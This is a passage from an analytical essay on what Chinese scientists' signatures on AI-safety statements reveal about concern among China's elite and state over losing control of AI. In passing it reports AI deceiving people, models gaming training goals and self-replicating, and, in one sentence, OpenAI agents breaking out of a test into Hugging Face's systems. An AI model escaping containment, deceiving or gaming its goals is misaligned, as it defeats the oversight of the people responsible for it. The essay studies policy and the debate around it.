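Several signatories also have a semi-official role through CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 during the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found eight member institutes and ten named experts on its website, but no director. AI Frontiers later named seven people as its leaders. Six have signed an IDAIS statement: Fu, Yao, Xue, Zeng, Wei and Xu Wei, vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua. The seventh is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

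Fu's position is informal. CnAISDA's website didn't mention her in June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues, even though she had announced in a newspaper article that the association was China's equivalent of other countries' institutes. She has since acted as its main public spokesperson.

Singer and colleagues found the claim by CnAISDA's leaders that they have government support credible, but couldn't establish the exact relationship. They describe CnAISDA as a coalition that speaks for China abroad and advises the government. It had no staff or budget of its own. Unlike the British institute, which tests models from companies based in Britain, it showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself. They think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that its views are in the minority in Chinese AI policy.

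In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a workshop that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai in July 2026, where Yao, Xue and Xu spoke to more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies.

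So the state is willing to let these people represent China on AI safety. That is a meaningful sign of trust, but it doesn't show that the government takes their advice at home. The CnAISDA posts and the signatures are also not independent evidence, because the association and the lists largely draw on one network centred on Tsinghua. If Fu counts under Tsinghua, 17 of the 25 IDAIS signatories work at one of CnAISDA's eight member institutes.

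### Who is missing

None of the four lists includes a serving Chinese minister or Party leader. Ong Chen Hui signed in Venice while working for a Singaporean government agency, so the organisers didn't exclude officials altogether. But a Chinese minister who signed a call for global red lines would seem to commit the government to them, and in Beijing and Shanghai the scientists were trying to persuade senior officials. The absence of these officials is therefore weak evidence of their private views.

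Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI signed either. This gap matters more for the claim about power over frontier models, because these companies train some of China's most important models. It isn't a sign that their leaders disagree, since there is no public record of whether IDAIS invited anyone from these companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did sign the industry alliance's commitments in 2024. It is unclear whether DeepSeek stayed for the July 2025 version. AI Frontiers reports that it was absent, while Concordia AI counts five new companies on top of the original 17. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered how DeepSeek tries to stop its models from gaming their training goals, and limits to cyberattack abilities in Moonshot's Kimi. These are signs of some safety work, but neither they nor the IDAIS signatures show that anyone at these companies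 fears extinction.

Zhou Bowen's absence is the strangest, because IDAIS lists him as an attendee in Shanghai and his laboratory was a partner in the meeting. In the same week, he announced several safety projects at the World AI Conference, the large annual event in Shanghai, including a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for dangers such as deception and self-replication. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international document on AI safety, also lists him on the steering committee with Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. It is hard to believe that he objected to the main message of the Shanghai statement. He may have disliked a particular sentence or felt that the head of a state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign, or his name may be missing from the website by mistake.

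Zheng Nanning is an even better example of how little a missing signature proves. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a delegate to three Party congresses. On 25 April 2025 he lectured the Politburo on AI, according to the official account translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Party staff vet these lectures closely, and ChinaTalk reports that a speaker may go through three rehearsals. Zheng would get the top grade for both scientific rank and access to the state, which none of the 25 signatories does.

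Zheng isn't on any of the four lists. But at the World AI Conference in July 2025, days after the Shanghai statement, he warned that once AI controls its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", which is very close to the loss of control that the signatories had described. Gao Wen, the academician who gave the Politburo's previous lecture on AI, in 2018, isn't on the lists either, although he co-wrote a 2021 paper on countering the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Counting signatures would miss both men. Zheng's warning took up only one slide of his talk, so it shows that he takes loss of control seriously, but not that he would have signed the Shanghai demands.

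## What the signatures show about concern among China's elite

The signatures are good evidence that a handful of eminent Chinese scientists take seriously the risk of losing control of AI, but poor evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. The Chinese state now voices some of the same fears, though it is hard to tell how much the signatories influenced this.

The signatures would prove that China's elite is worried only if the signatories believe what they signed, they are typical of the people who lead Chinese AI, and their concern reaches the government.

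### Do the signatories believe what they signed?

The best way to check whether signatories meant what they signed is to see whether they say similar things in their own words, and Zeng Yi clearly does. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might replace humankind and cause its extinction, in both the short and the long term. MIRI also quotes a 2024 interview in which Zeng said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "will see humans as humans see ants". Zeng repeated the extinction warning in China three years after the UN speech, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, and a Chinese news site put it in a headline, 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"). This makes it unlikely that Zeng signed only to please foreign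 colleagues.

In June 2025, a month before the Shanghai meeting, Andrew Yao warned that large models will start deceiving people once they are intelligent enough, and he urged others to take existential risks seriously, according to MIRI. Deception was the main subject of the Shanghai statement, so Yao probably already believed what he signed.

The evidence for Xue Lan is weaker. In April 2026 he and Zeng spoke at a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG (2026), called it a joint warning about such risks. MIRI writes that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. Xue may well share that concern, but the only remark of his that MIRI quotes is about governance, a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented and ineffective.

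#### Other appeals

Some of the 29 people in the combined count also signed other appeals, two of which call for more than any CAIS or IDAIS statement does.

| Appeal | What it asks for | Signatories among the 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause on developing models larger than GPT-4 | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | International red lines for AI | Tang Jie, Brian Tse, Huang Tiejun, Xianyuan Zhan |
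| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

That makes at least seven of the 29. Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue's institute, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines but isn't among the 29.

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the strongest demand of the three. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirms that Yao signed. The evidence that Zhang signed comes from press coverage such as The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The newsletter doesn't mention this Zhang, but it gives only a few names as examples. It lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives, without naming the company. This is probably Zhang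 Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. If so, his call for a ban on superintelligence would be more surprising than anything on the IDAIS lists.

#### Other reasons to sign

People also sign statements for reasons other than belief. Those who attend an IDAIS meeting spend several days with some of the world's best-known computer scientists and sometimes meet senior officials. The statements call for international cooperation, which suits the Chinese government because it objects to American export controls. RealAI sells products that make AI systems more secure, so its chief executive, Tian Tian, benefits when people worry about AI.

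Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about safety largely to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. This could apply to some of the fourteen people who signed only one IDAIS statement, but it is a bad explanation for Yao or Zeng. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA, Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before IDAIS existed.

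Logogram rejects the idea that Chinese experts express concern mainly to mislead foreigners, because most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences. This is a good argument about the speeches, but it is less helpful for the IDAIS statements, which are addressed partly to foreigners.

Belief also doesn't always lead to action. Huang Tiejun wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021 and signed the pause letter in 2023. But by 2025 he was arguing that the world should strengthen its defenses rather than limit AI's capabilities. According to Logogram, BAAI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, who signed none of the statements, runs a laboratory that Logogram credits with much of China's best work on testing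 AI for dangerous capabilities. Two people can't establish a pattern, but a laboratory's spending on safety is probably a better guide to its director's priorities than a signature.

### Are they typical of China's AI elite?

The signatures aren't a reliable measure of concern among China's elite, because the IDAIS organisers chose whom to invite. Five of the fifteen Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked for the meeting's two Chinese co-hosts: Yao, Xu Wei and He Tianxing for the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Refusing to sign may also be awkward for someone whose employer is hosting the meeting.

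The number of names shows little about how common concern is among China's senior AI researchers. Suppose China had 5,000 researchers senior enough to invite (the figure is invented). If only 2% of them feared losing control of AI, that would still be 100 people, four times as many as have signed an IDAIS statement. The organisers could therefore have filled the same lists whether almost all researchers agreed with them or almost all disagreed. Measuring how many agree would take a survey with a known sample and response rate.

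The CAIS list was open to anyone whose identity the Center could verify, so it doesn't just reflect who was invited. Only about 1% of its signatories were Chinese, but this doesn't show that Chinese scientists are indifferent, because many people in China may never have heard about the statement or seen a reason to join a foreign campaign.

Some prominent people in China play down the risk. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Xu suggested Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". Xu didn't deny that the risks exist and acknowledged the need for balance, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Yao, who signed a call for a ban that might one day cover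 the same technology. Huawei is also much more powerful than any company whose leaders signed an IDAIS statement, with the possible exception of ByteDance.

Scepticism also appears in the Party press. Yang Jianlei, one of three scholars in 红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang argues that AI is a tool without consciousness or values of its own. "Replacing" could mean either taking jobs or wiping people out, so the passage isn't clearly about extinction. Yang's argument also doesn't address the usual worry about loss of control, which is that a system could cause great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, whether or not it is conscious.

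Some eminent scientists share the concern but aren't on the lists. Zhang Bo, an academician who helped found the field of AI in China, has warned that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them". He is also chief scientist at RealAI, so he has the same commercial incentive as Tian Tian. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", though this is a much narrower worry about systems that act on their own.

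So there are senior people on both sides, and the signatures don't show which side is larger.

### Does their concern reach the state?

Chinese officials do talk about losing control of AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces the idea through several official documents. The table also includes the latest framework, which MIRI quotes, and an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* (求是).

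| Source | What it says | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Guidance, not law |
| Second version, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A principle of "preventing loss of control", but still guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour |
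| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | A direction for policy, without a specific rule |
| Third version of the framework, September 2026 | AI's development may "exceed human anticipation and control" | Attention and vigilance |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | AI may threaten human survival | Nothing by itself |

Of these, the May guidelines come closest to a practical obligation, but they cover how companies manage agents, not whether anyone should build a superintelligence. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, so stronger rules may follow.

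The *Qiushi* article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), contains the most striking language. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. This warning is about as strong as what the scientists signed at Ditchley, but it takes up one sentence in a long article that is mostly about unequal access to AI, fragmented international rules and export controls.

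Eleven days later, the journal's website, 求是网, published the article's proposals separately in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and equitable system of global AI governance"). They include red lines and keeping AI under human control, but this version omits the threat to human survival. It recommends starting international cooperation in less sensitive fields, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and lists autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection as topics for longer-term dialogue. This offers little support for hopes of an early agreement on superintelligence.

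It is harder to establish whether the signatories influenced any of this. The timing is consistent with influence, since the first framework came out six months after the Beijing statement, and people such as Yao, Xue and Fu Ying have access to officials. But China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already called for a way to "press the stop button" in July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting, at the same Security Council briefing where Zeng spoke.

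Events abroad probably mattered too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026). It says that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. The experts it names are Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and, as the sceptic, Yann LeCun. It mentions none of the Chinese signatories. This is only weak evidence that the signatories had little influence, because they could have given advice in private.

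### The hopeful and the sceptical readings

MIRI's two memos, from July and October 2026, give the fullest version of the hopeful reading, collecting statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. In July, MIRI wrote that Xi had warned "that AI could escape human control". In October, it sensibly removed this gloss and kept only the quotation, in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Xi's words imply that loss of control is possible, but a government can prepare for a danger without thinking it likely. MIRI also added the third framework in October, which is better evidence than most of the July memo.

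The main problem with the memos is that MIRI chose the quotations because they were promising. Several, such as Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework with broad consensus, could come from someone who has never thought about extinction. None of the quotations commits China to slowing AI development. In September 2026, when American researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity, the Chinese government dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for slower development as an attempt to hold China back. The *Qiushi* commentary on the Hugging Face incident likewise says refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

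Sceptics think Beijing mainly fears AI's social and political effects. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an earlier Straits Times column by Thorbecke, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. It cites a 13 September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, puts deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and doesn't mention human extinction. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) similarly describes China's AI race as inseparable from keeping the Party in control.

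This reading seems right about the government's priorities. But Chen is the minister of state security, so we would expect him to write about threats to state security, and his silence on extinction is weak evidence of what other officials think. By then, the cyberspace regulator had been publishing loss-of-control scenarios for two years. The Party also has its own reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, since it cares so much about control.

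In its summary of the Reuters report, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". This view fits most of the official language better than either reading does. Officials accept that AI could get out of control but seem to expect that standards, monitoring and emergency plans can prevent it. Yao's call for a ban on superintelligence suggests he is less confident.

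### Is the topic at least politically permitted?

One of the safer conclusions to draw from the signatures is that prominent people in China are allowed to voice concern about AI safety. Logogram points out that they generally avoid expressing views that conflict with Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. Twenty-five people, including the heads of state-backed institutes, signed the IDAIS statements over two years, and they would not have done so if the subject were forbidden. Tsinghua IIIS also publicised the London signing on its website.

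In September 2026 the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report on the Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). That report and the *Qiushi* article are more direct evidence than the signatures that Chinese people are allowed to discuss extinction. The signatures are more useful as evidence about 2023 and 2024, before the regulator had published its first loss-of-control scenario.

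Chinese scientists may be allowed to discuss the risk but not to support every remedy. The *Global Times* also attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Yao had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence almost a year earlier, and he doesn't seem to have lost his semi-official role over it, since he was still speaking at a CnAISDA event in July 2026. But a junior researcher might not expect the same tolerance.
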